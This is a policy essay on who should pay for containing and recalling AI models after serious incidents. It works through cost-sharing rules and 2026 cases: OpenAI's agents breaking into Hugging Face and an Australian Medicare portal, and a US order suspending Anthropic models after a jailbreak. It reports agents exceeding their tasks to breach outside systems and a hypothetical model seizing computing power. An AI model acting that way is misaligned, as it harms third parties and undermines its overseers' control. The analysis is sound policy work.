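# Sharing the cost of emergency containment and recall after a serious AI incident

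## What containment and recall cost, and who could pay

After a serious incident involving an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone has to stop the system, find out what it did, repair the computers it reached and give its users an alternative. Some of the cost falls on organisations that neither built the system nor chose to use it. The developer trains a model and controls its release. A deployer uses a developer's model in its own product or operations, as a bank might for its help desk. A third party has no contract for the system but is harmed by it, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, was when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

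Response costs are what these organisations and public agencies spend on the emergency. They cover containment, investigation, clean-up, withdrawal, recall and replacement of the lost service. Containment is any action that stops the system from doing further harm, from suspending one account to shutting the model down. Withdrawal means ending the supply of a model to new or existing users, and recall means getting back, disabling or replacing copies that others already hold. Compensation for the harm itself is separate and usually comes later. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, resolves how liability is divided among developers, deployers and end users, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which draws on a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025.

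### How a response runs

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out an early plan for the emergency. It applies the cycle that computer security teams already follow (prepare, monitor, act, recover) to AI models already in use. A developer can block particular users, limit how often anyone uses the model, remove features such as web browsing, forbid risky applications, or shut the model down. The developer can also combine these measures, so a response need not start with a shutdown.

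When a model runs on the developer's own computers and customers reach it over the internet, the response takes fairly few steps. Monitoring software or a customer raises an alarm, and staff check whether it is real. They contain the problem, warn regulators and any developers whose models may share the fault, and look for the cause. Fixing the cause can take far longer than containing the problem, because a changed model needs testing and the repair may introduce new faults. The developer then restores the service or retires the model, and settles refunds.

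O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented night shift. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 percent of a model's answers stop matching the questions. An automatic limit, set at 3 percent, cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone or something is hijacking customers' requests, and its leader orders a full shutdown without waking the chief executive. The cause turns out to be the model itself, which was taking computing power from its other users. The firm then cancels planned training runs and holds back its older models until it has checked them for the same behaviour. These last decisions are more expensive than the few hours spent stopping the model, and they leave customers with no earlier version to fall back on.

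Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers much graver events, in which a system operates outside anyone's control. He separates containment from neutralisation (removing the threat before lifting containment) because a contained system may have left dormant copies on other machines. He also counts the damage from containment itself. His more severe measures include cutting networks and, at the extreme, shutting down power supplies.

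Governments have so far focused on incident reporting. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes China's four phases of emergency management, from prevention to reconstruction, which a standards committee adapted for generative AI services in guidelines issued in September 2025. The paper compares these with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives providers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours when people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would go further by allowing a government agency to coordinate containment after the developer reports the incident, which it would have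 to do within 24 hours. As described in these papers, the schemes set who must report to whom and how quickly, but they don't assign the cost of containment.

Containment costs more when an agency learns of an incident late, because it has more systems to clean. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU's AI Act and SB 53 mostly require a report only after harm has occurred, even when the developer saw the dangerous event but could not see what followed.

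Containment and recall get harder once deployers have built the model into their own products. The developer can still cut access, but doing so may break every application that depends on the model. O'Brien and colleagues want deployers to arrange substitutes in advance: an earlier model, ordinary software, or people doing the work by hand. Power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure require still more work. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, includes quarantine, preservation of evidence, manual operation, coordination with suppliers and legal reporting, all while the service keeps running. Some deployers also hold the model's weights (the numbers that make it run) on their own machines under licence. The developer cannot cut access to those copies itself, so it needs a contract that obliges the deployer to comply.

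Even finding the affected products can be slow. The Future Society's experts reported that investigators often cannot tell which system was involved, how its deployer had modified it, or where else it was running. They also thought many response plans exist only on paper. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements, and incident response playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services, a conflict the paper discloses, though other items on its list would earn such firms more than playbooks would.

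### Why downloadable models resist recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and run the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer that hosts its model can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this to a copy someone has downloaded. Whoever has that copy can, without telling anyone, retrain it, remove its safety features, build it into another product and pass it on.

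Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe two cases involving OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights. Users were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

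An open-weight model can be only partly recalled. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting sites can take a model down, which makes casual misuse harder, but determined users can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Firms that built the old version into their products inherit its flaws. Researchers are working on fingerprints that would trace a modified copy to its source, though the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that such marks are harder to maintain in open models than in hosted ones.

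Much of the work of containing an open-weight model therefore falls on hosting sites and the businesses that hold copies. Hosting sites search for copies and altered versions and remove them. Each business with a copy has to discover that it has one, disable it and replace it. These parties cannot easily recover their costs from the developer because, as *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes, it is hard to link an attack to a particular open model when the attacker ran it privately and kept no records. However, a deployer with its own copy keeps its service when the developer withdraws the model, so if that copy is safe for its purpose, the deployer avoids the cost of an abrupt replacement.

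### The bill, and who pays it first

| Response cost | Who usually pays first |
|---|---|
| Cutting access, limiting functions, shutting down | The developer for a hosted model; each holder of a copy for a downloadable one |
| Investigation: forensic specialists, lawyers, searches of logs | Every organisation that has to know what happened to its own systems |
| Clean-up: removing the AI system or its code, closing the holes it used, restoring data | The owner of the affected computers, often a third party |
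| Withdrawal: notices to customers, administration of refunds | The developer |
| Recall: tracing, disabling or replacing copies | Hosting sites and users, with repairs from the developer if it offers them |
| Replacement: another model, older software, extra staff | The deployer |
| Coordination, public warnings, protection of essential services | Public agencies |

Much of this cost is for outside help hired at emergency rates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how cyber insurers keep lawyers, forensic firms and public relations consultants on call at pre-agreed rates, and how product recall insurers do the same with logistics specialists. The report predicts that AI insurers will make similar arrangements, but describes the technical skill of containing a misbehaving AI system as still in its early stages.

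Response costs and compensation can arise from the same event. If an AI scheduler fails in a hospital, overtime for staff who book appointments by hand is a response cost, and a payment to a patient harmed by a missed appointment is compensation. Response spending reduces the total loss, whereas compensation moves a loss from one party to another after it has happened. That is a good reason to fund the response quickly, before fault is settled.

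It is not always clear which spending counts as response. Gomez and colleagues separate four layers of recovery: stopping the spread, regaining control, restoring the technical systems, and restoring society to its earlier state. Spending on the first two is plainly response, and so is most of the technical repair. But social recovery has no obvious end, so if a fund covered it, the fund's limits would be hard to defend.

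### Three principles and three moments

Under the causer-pays principle, the party whose system or conduct caused the incident bears the cost. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gain from the response share the cost in proportion to their gain. Under the ability-to-pay principle, firms with more revenue or assets contribute more, regardless of fault or gain.

The argument for making the causer pay is mostly about incentives. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the usual version, that a firm that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, adds in a model bill on product liability that only developers have access to the design choices, training data and controls that decide whether a model is reasonably safe. The Institute also asserts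 that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto deployers. The bill is an advocate's draft rather than a survey of contracts, but if the practice is as common as the Institute believes, the party that pays may be neither the causer nor the party best able to prevent another incident.

Establishing the cause is also difficult. According to The Future Society, developers understand the model and deployers see how it behaves in use, but confidentiality clauses stop them from sharing what they know, so each can plausibly blame the other. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability after the event inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. A firm whose own research may become evidence against it has a reason to do less research.

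Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets would not cover the harm it might do. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that such a firm disregards any liability above what it owns. For example, a firm with $150 million and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm creates an expected harm of $10 million. But the firm itself stands to lose only $1.5 million on average, so it would rationally spend no more than that on removing the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect from environmental liability. It also explains the standard remedy, compulsory insurance, which makes the firm pay for the expected loss each year through premiums. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure against debts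 it would never pay. Most incidents would not come close to exhausting the assets of the largest AI developers, but they could exhaust a start-up's.

The unpaid share consists of costs that the responsible party cannot pay, that have no identifiable responsible party, or that exceed a legal limit on liability. The obvious ways to cover it are to charge those who benefit from containment (beneficiary pays) or those with the most means (ability to pay), but both have weaknesses. The gains from containment are losses that never happened, so they cannot be measured directly, and every beneficiary has a reason to understate its own. Beneficiaries may also try free riding, or enjoying protection that only others fund, and a voluntary pool can break up when enough members try it. Revenue, as a measure of ability to pay, is much easier to verify. But a charge on revenue makes a large careful firm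 pay for a small careless one, which invites moral hazard, where firms take less care because others will bear part of the cost.

The money can also be raised before, during or after an incident. A standing fund collects it beforehand so that it can be spent at once, which matters when software fails quickly. O'Brien and colleagues note that a faulty trading program cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012. But someone has to guess how large the fund should be, and money sits idle if the guess is too high. If money is raised during the incident, whoever is closest to it pays or borrows and hopes to recover the money later. This needs no institution, but it fails when that party has no cash or doubts that anyone will repay it. An after-the-event charge collects from a defined group once the cost is known. By then whoever caused the incident may be bankrupt, leaving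 the rest of the group to pay. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that developers could pool large losses as shipowners do in their mutual insurance clubs, with part of the payout going to a member that has to withdraw a model. They note that such a club would need rules against free riders.

### The incentive to delay

A developer that considers only its own costs and losses will withdraw a model when withdrawal costs it less than the loss it expects to bear from keeping the model in use. Its decision can differ from the best one for society, which is to withdraw the model when the total cost of withdrawal is less than the total expected loss.

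Suppose a developer finds a fault in its model and puts the chance of a serious incident at 10 percent. The incident would cost everyone together $1.5 billion, including clean-up, so the expected loss is $150 million. Withdrawing the model would remove the risk. It would cost the developer $60 million in engineering, refunds and lost sales, and its deployers $20 million in switching to something else. The total of $80 million is well below $150 million, and the true social cost is lower still because some of the lost sales would move to rivals. Society would therefore be better off if the model were withdrawn. But the developer expects courts to make it pay only a third of any loss, because the rest would be hard to trace or covered by its contracts. Its own expected loss is $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it would certainly lose by withdrawing the model, so it keeps the model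 running.

Either of two changes would reverse the developer's decision to wait. If it expected to bear more than 40 percent of the loss, waiting would cost it more than $60 million. Alternatively, someone else could cover more than $10 million of its withdrawal costs. This is the argument for a shared fund, though such a fund would also create moral hazard. A strict causer-pays rule could strengthen the incentive to wait. If the developer also had to reimburse its deployers' $20 million, withdrawing would cost it $80 million, and the gap between the cost of withdrawing and the cost of waiting would grow from $10 million to $30 million unless the rule also raised what the developer would owe for waiting.

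O'Brien and colleagues expect reluctance of this kind to grow. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either. A developer that withdraws a model used in thousands of products risks breaking them and losing customers to a competitor whose model is still available. Delay is sometimes reasonable, because many alarms are false and an unnecessary withdrawal hurts customers as well as the developer. A developer whose contracts let it cut off customers without compensating them might withdraw too readily, since it ignores their losses.

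### The worked incident

In an invented case for comparing the rules, developer A withdraws a model after a serious incident. Response costs total $400 million: $100 million incurred by A, $120 million by deployers, $80 million by third parties and $100 million by public agencies. A can pay $150 million in total. It has 10 percent of the industry's revenue, and its rivals B, C and D have 20, 30 and 40 percent.

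Containment avoids a further loss of $2 billion, of which $600 million would have fallen on the rival developers, $600 million on deployers and $800 million on the public. The response would therefore still be good value at five times the price, and the only difficulty is deciding who pays.

Under a causer-pays rule, A owes the whole $400 million. After spending $100 million on its own part of the response, it has $50 million left to cover the other $300 million, or about 17 cents on the dollar. If the remaining claimants share that money in proportion to their costs, the result is as follows.

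| Who spent the money | Response cost | Paid by A | Unpaid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $100m | $100m | $0 |
| Deployers | $120m | $20m | $100m |
| Third parties | $80m | $13m | $67m |
| Public agencies | $100m | $17m | $83m |
| Total | $400m | $150m | $250m |

The 17-cent figure is optimistic because it assumes that nobody is claiming compensation. If injured parties held another $700 million of claims with equal rank, A's $50 million would have to cover $1 billion of claims, and each claimant would get 5 cents on the dollar.

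The beneficiary-pays principle would divide the unpaid $250 million according to how much each group gained from the containment. Rival developers would pay $75 million, deployers $75 million and the public $100 million. If the rivals alone covered the $250 million in proportion to their revenue, B would owe about $56 million, C $83 million and D $111 million. As a group, they would still be $350 million better off than without the containment.

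None of the $2 billion would have been A's own loss, so its financial reason to act depends on what others could later recover from it. A loses its $150 million whether it contains the incident and pays what it can, or does nothing and the claims arrive. If it does nothing, there is also some chance that the claims never arrive. Under causer pays, A's managers therefore have no financial reason to act quickly, though they may still do so out of conscience, to protect their reputations, or because a government orders them to.

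## Who paid after OpenAI's agents entered outside systems in 2026

In two incidents in 2026, nobody had agreed beforehand who would pay for the response, and each organisation initially paid for its own work. Both involved AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) that OpenAI was running inside the company. The agents went beyond their tasks and entered outside systems without permission. In June, one entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face.

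### Hugging Face

Hugging Face began its response without knowing who the intruder was. CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview with the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, puts the attack at 17,000 actions in four and a half days. According to Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code because they could not tell an investigation from an attack. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. It also replaced stolen credentials, reported the break-in to the authorities and told the public on 16 July. The model was free to download, but the response still required paid staff and computers, and Hugging Face does not appear to have published what they cost.

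OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, the response involved teams from the whole company, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour. Engineers stopped the tests, removed the agents' access and began rebuilding the affected computers, database and storage. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the research model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it.

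One part of this work has a published cost estimate. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that they had used AI to search more than 7 billion logs. The search took 3 million hours on GPUs, the kind of chip that runs AI models. Infrastructure experts valued that time at about $4 million if OpenAI used its older chips and $15 million if it used newer ones, or roughly $1.30 to $5 per GPU hour. Forlini thought $7 million was a safe guess.

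That figure leaves out salaries and the cost of lawyers, CrowdStrike and rebuilding. It may not be extra spending, because OpenAI could have moved the computing power from its research budget. But delayed research is also a loss, and one of OpenAI's engineers told the conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

Other companies bore smaller costs. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce faults in the JFrog software that OpenAI had been running, and to test the repairs. By 28 July OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that there could be more. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, a rival developer, searched its own records and found three unrelated cases of its models doing the same kind of thing.

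The authorities had a report to deal with, and Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI pledged to support a joint investigation. It is unclear how much this cost public agencies.

### A request for computing power instead of damages

In late July Delangue asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents had done, so that any researcher could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences. The computing power would go toward future protection, mostly for other people. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, likened this request to an invoice, but an invoice would list what Hugging Face had already spent. Even if OpenAI had agreed at once, Hugging Face would still have paid for its own investigation and clean-up.

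Meeting the request would also have cost OpenAI less than $100 million if the two companies had valued the computing power at OpenAI's commercial prices. Forlini cites an earlier report that OpenAI made a 70 percent margin on computing. At that margin, OpenAI would spend about $30 million to supply $100 million of computing.

OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. Delangue told CNN soon afterwards that the two companies were having good talks, and he ruled out a lawsuit. According to a Russian-language account of the interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he thought cooperation mattered more than confrontation at this stage of AI, and his company of about 200 employees had neither the resources nor the wish to spend years in court against the largest developers. He still wanted the law to hold companies responsible for such errors.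 His decision not to sue is therefore weak evidence that he thought Hugging Face should bear the cost, since a small firm may believe it is owed money but that it can't afford to sue for it.

OpenAI's technical report partly met Delangue's request for records. It contains a long chronology, and METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour for themselves. But Delangue wanted the underlying records so that researchers would not have to rely on a company's summary. Neither company appears to have announced an agreement on the records or the computing power by early December 2026.

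Fortune (2026) had reported on 3 September that Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for about $13 billion. Nvidia could easily afford a lawsuit, so Delangue's argument about 200 employees is now weak. But Nvidia also sells chips to OpenAI, which gives it a commercial reason not to sue, so a claim may be no more likely than before.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian response started almost twelve weeks after the agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent was researching medical spending and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible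 for Medicare, until 10 September.

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it about 36 hours later. After the weekend, they began to check whether the weakness was real. Analysts worked overnight while colleagues repaired and strengthened the system, and on 15 September the team confirmed that it was. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials did not hear of the weakness until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

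The work then spread to other parts of the government. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* names three more public bodies whose systems the agent may have affected: a national health institute, a New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. The federal government set up a taskforce, and government agencies carried out a rapid review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

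OpenAI contributed its retrospective review, the notification, and an offer to brief the agency's security teams and supply evidence. Its review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, deleted data or kept lasting access. If that is right, nearly all the cost of the incident came from establishing that little had happened, and a rule that covered only compensation for harm would give Australia almost nothing.

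The cost of the Australian work is unclear. Much of it was the time of salaried officials, which is hard to assign to a single incident. Some of it was avoidable, since OpenAI wrote about four weeks after learning of the entry, and the government took several more days to get the news to the people in charge. It would probably be fair for OpenAI to pay for the investigation and for Services Australia to pay for improving its own monitoring, which it needed to do anyway. It is harder to say who should pay for fixing the weakness, because Services Australia would have had to fix it eventually, but perhaps not overnight.

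### One firm's error or a shared risk

People disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's own mistake or an example of a danger that every developer of advanced AI faces. Jacobs reports that some security researchers blamed human error and pointed to a test environment that OpenAI may not have isolated properly. OpenAI's technical report presents the lessons as applying to the entire industry. OpenAI took a similar position on later incidents in tests that outside evaluators ran on its models, saying that security has to improve wherever people test such models.

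Delangue's statements support both views. He called the break-in the first autonomous cyberattack by AI agents and thought it deserved an equally unprecedented response. But he told CBS News that engineers had built an autonomous system and made some mistakes, and he compared the result to a dishwasher that leaks after someone puts in the wrong product.

This disagreement affects who should pay. If OpenAI simply made a mistake, it should reimburse Hugging Face, and developers that isolated their tests properly owe nothing. If any developer could have had the same accident, those that avoided it this year were partly lucky, and there is a case for charging all developers. OpenAI has a financial interest in treating the risk as shared, because that would spread the cost. Hugging Face has an interest in this too, since its users would get the new defences.

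However, developers do not all have to share the cost of an incident just because they all run the risk of one. Many places require all drivers to carry insurance because any of them may crash, but a driver who runs a red light is still responsible for the damage. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, which is a reason to charge it for July's costs. Anthropic's three cases are a reason to expect more such incidents at other firms, and so for developers to pay jointly for defences against them. Delangue's $100 million request conflates these two kinds of cost, because it would have one firm pay for protection that the whole field needs.

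A voluntary effort to share that protection was already under way. Shortly after Delangue published his requests, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that would develop security methods using both open and closed models. Hugging Face joined, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI can benefit from any useful defences the alliance publishes without having contributed, although it may spend as much on its own.

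Better evidence would narrow the dispute, and OpenAI holds most of it. Delangue told CBS News that the agents' records would help to show whether the cause was a human mistake, a fault in the surrounding system or a fault in the AI. When his interviewer raised a "kill switch" bill, which would let the US government order dangerous models to shut down, he argued for compulsory disclosure of such attacks instead. Jacobs points out that publishing the records could expose how OpenAI's models behave with their safeguards loosened and set an expectation for other firms. As a compromise, OpenAI could give the records in confidence to an independent reviewer appointed to divide the costs. This would be a separate task from METR and Redwood Research's review of the agents' behaviour.

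### What Daybreak pays for

On 3 September OpenAI promised $1 billion, ten times the commitment Delangue had asked for, to help organisations with small security budgets defend essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Daybreak is OpenAI's line of cybersecurity models and products. The intended recipients include water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits, and the volunteers and firms that maintain open-source software. The offer starts in the United States and will later extend to other countries. OpenAI wants recipients to use up the subsidy within six months.

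Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* states that the money is credit towards OpenAI's own products. A water company could use it to check old software for weaknesses, examine suspicious activity and test repairs. OpenAI also offers training and technical help, some of it through a pilot with an organisation that shares security information among American public bodies. Such help could prevent some incidents and shorten others.

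Daybreak credit doesn't reimburse victims for what they spent. OpenAI will choose recipients by what they protect and how few resources they have, regardless of whether its agents ever entered their systems. Recipients cannot use the credit to pay forensic specialists, lawyers or overtime. No one has a right to the credit, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that expressing interest guarantees neither eligibility nor funding. OpenAI made its announcement a week before it told Services Australia about the breach, and mentioned neither Hugging Face nor Medicare in it.

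Even as help in kind, Daybreak suits these two victims poorly. Hugging Face might have qualified as a supporter of open-source software, but a company that Nvidia is buying would be hard to describe as short of resources. Services Australia is a national agency, and the offer did not yet cover Australia. OpenAI also offered American government bodies a 50 percent discount on Daybreak Blue, its service for common defensive work, so an agency that accepts still pays OpenAI half the price. The more specialised Daybreak Red stayed at the standard commercial price.

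The $1 billion figure also overstates what OpenAI gives up. If the 70 percent margin that Forlini cites applied here, $1 billion of credit would cost OpenAI about $300 million to supply, and some recipients would presumably become paying customers when their credit ran out. A small water utility may still find the help very valuable. But the $1 billion is the price of the products to customers, so it cannot be compared with the response costs of July or September as if it were cash.

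### Suing for response costs

A victim that can't recover its losses through a contract or a fund can sue. In an ordinary negligence claim, it must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused a loss the law allows it to recover. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to prove causation and a recoverable loss.

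Hugging Face would have an unusually good case on causation. Its investigators and OpenAI's found the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI has publicly accepted that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face could also use OpenAI's technical report to argue carelessness. An alert in late June led staff to one of the cybersecurity tests, and they advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses and that the danger is clear only in hindsight. It could also point to weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security, which in many courts would reduce the award. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer's research may become evidence against it, and the same concern applies to incident reports, because a more candid report is more useful to a claimant.

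The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. Common-law courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for financial loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to property. Staff time spent reading logs looks very much like that kind of loss. A victim can argue that an intruder who changes a computer system has damaged it, and some courts may agree. The argument is harder to make when the agent deleted nothing and left no lasting access, as OpenAI maintains about the Medicare portal.

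Public agencies in the United States also face courts that have generally refused to let a government recover the ordinary cost of emergency services from whoever caused the emergency, unless a statute provides for it. The courts reason that taxpayers already fund those services and that legislatures should decide when to charge for them. Australia would argue its case under different law, and TechRadar reports that Albanese warned of legal consequences.

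American hacking law covers a broader type of loss. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for the reasonable cost of responding to an offence. But its rules on unauthorised access apply only to intentional access, and it excludes claims for negligent software design. OpenAI insists that its models did things the company did not intend. Forlini notes that it is legally unsettled whether such agents should be treated as extensions of the company, and a claim under the Act could depend on that.

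Suing is also expensive, because each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. Suppose a small company has spent $2 million on its response, has a 60 percent chance of recovering all of it, and would pay $1 million in legal fees. On average it would recover $1.2 million and gain $200,000 after fees, perhaps after several years. If its chance of recovery were 50 percent, the average gain would be zero. Many victims would sensibly drop the claim, and a developer that expects this has less reason to prevent the incident.

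Costs can therefore go unpaid even when the responsible party is known and able to pay. OpenAI had identified itself and had ample money, but a claim against it may not have been worth the trouble for Hugging Face.

### The worked incident when costs stay where they fall

If nobody makes a claim in the worked incident, each party bears its own costs. Organisations other than A bear three quarters of the total, and A keeps the $50 million it could still have paid. The rival developers contribute nothing, although the response saved them $600 million in losses.

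Negligence claims could change this division. Suppose A's contracts prevent deployers from suing and the law bars the public agencies' claims, so only the third parties sue, and they win in full. A has $50 million left, so the third parties recover $50 million of their $80 million, before legal fees.

| Who bears the cost | Costs stay where they fall | Causer pays, all claimants share equally in proportion | Only third parties sue and win |
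|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $100m | $150m | $150m |
| Deployers | $120m | $100m | $120m |
| Third parties | $80m | $67m | $30m |
| Public agencies | $100m | $83m | $100m |
| Total | $400m | $400m | $400m |

The third parties do better under the lawsuit than under the proportional rule, but entirely at the expense of deployers and public agencies. Parties other than A still bear $250 million in total, because A cannot pay any more.

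The choice of rule matters much more when the developer is as rich as OpenAI. A causer-pays rule would relieve everyone else of the whole $300 million if A could pay in full, but it relieves them of only $50 million because A is poor. Leaving costs where they fall therefore most benefits a developer that could have afforded the bill.

Leaving costs where they fall also gives A even less reason to act than a causer-pays rule would. Responding costs A $100 million, while waiting costs it nothing unless the people harmed by the delay later sue and win. Under causer pays, A loses $150 million whether it responds or waits.

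## Models withdrawn by government order

OpenAI itself decided when to stop the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. When a government orders a withdrawal, the developer and its customers bear costs that never appear in the government's budget, and officials may learn afterwards that there was no danger. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

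### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model or release it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). One customer later claimed in court that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*).

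The order did not cover American users. Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Much of the disruption therefore came from the short notice. A developer that knew months ahead that it might have to exclude foreign users could build the necessary checks and keep serving its domestic customers.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tried could produce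 the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the government had published no reasons to weigh against it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the order.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the company's product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

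These provisions probably do not reach a model that stays on Anthropic's computers. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never obtains the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that foreign laboratories can extract Fable's abilities by training their own models on enough of its answers. This argument looks weak because the existing rules exclude merely potential access to a technology. The official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global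 (2026).

The restrictions ended in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but left Fable 5 restricted. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, about 18 days after switching it off. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research.

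It is still unclear whether the order was a mistake. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented" by the models. That wording could mean either that the new classifier removed a real danger or that the order was a false alarm officials preferred not to admit. If the law promised compensation for mistaken orders, someone would have to decide which it was before anyone was paid.

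### What the suspension cost

Customers lost a model that had been available for three days. The loss was probably small for most of them, because Anthropic's other models, including the slightly older Opus 4.8, kept working throughout and customers could switch to those. Anthropic does not appear to have paid for the work of switching.

Some firms had already come to rely on the new model. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It said it had lost its main development tool overnight and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). This is the claimant's own account, and Legion can have used Fable 5 for only a few days. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled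 that it would seek an injunction, but neither remedy would have compensated it for the lost time. The controls ended a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

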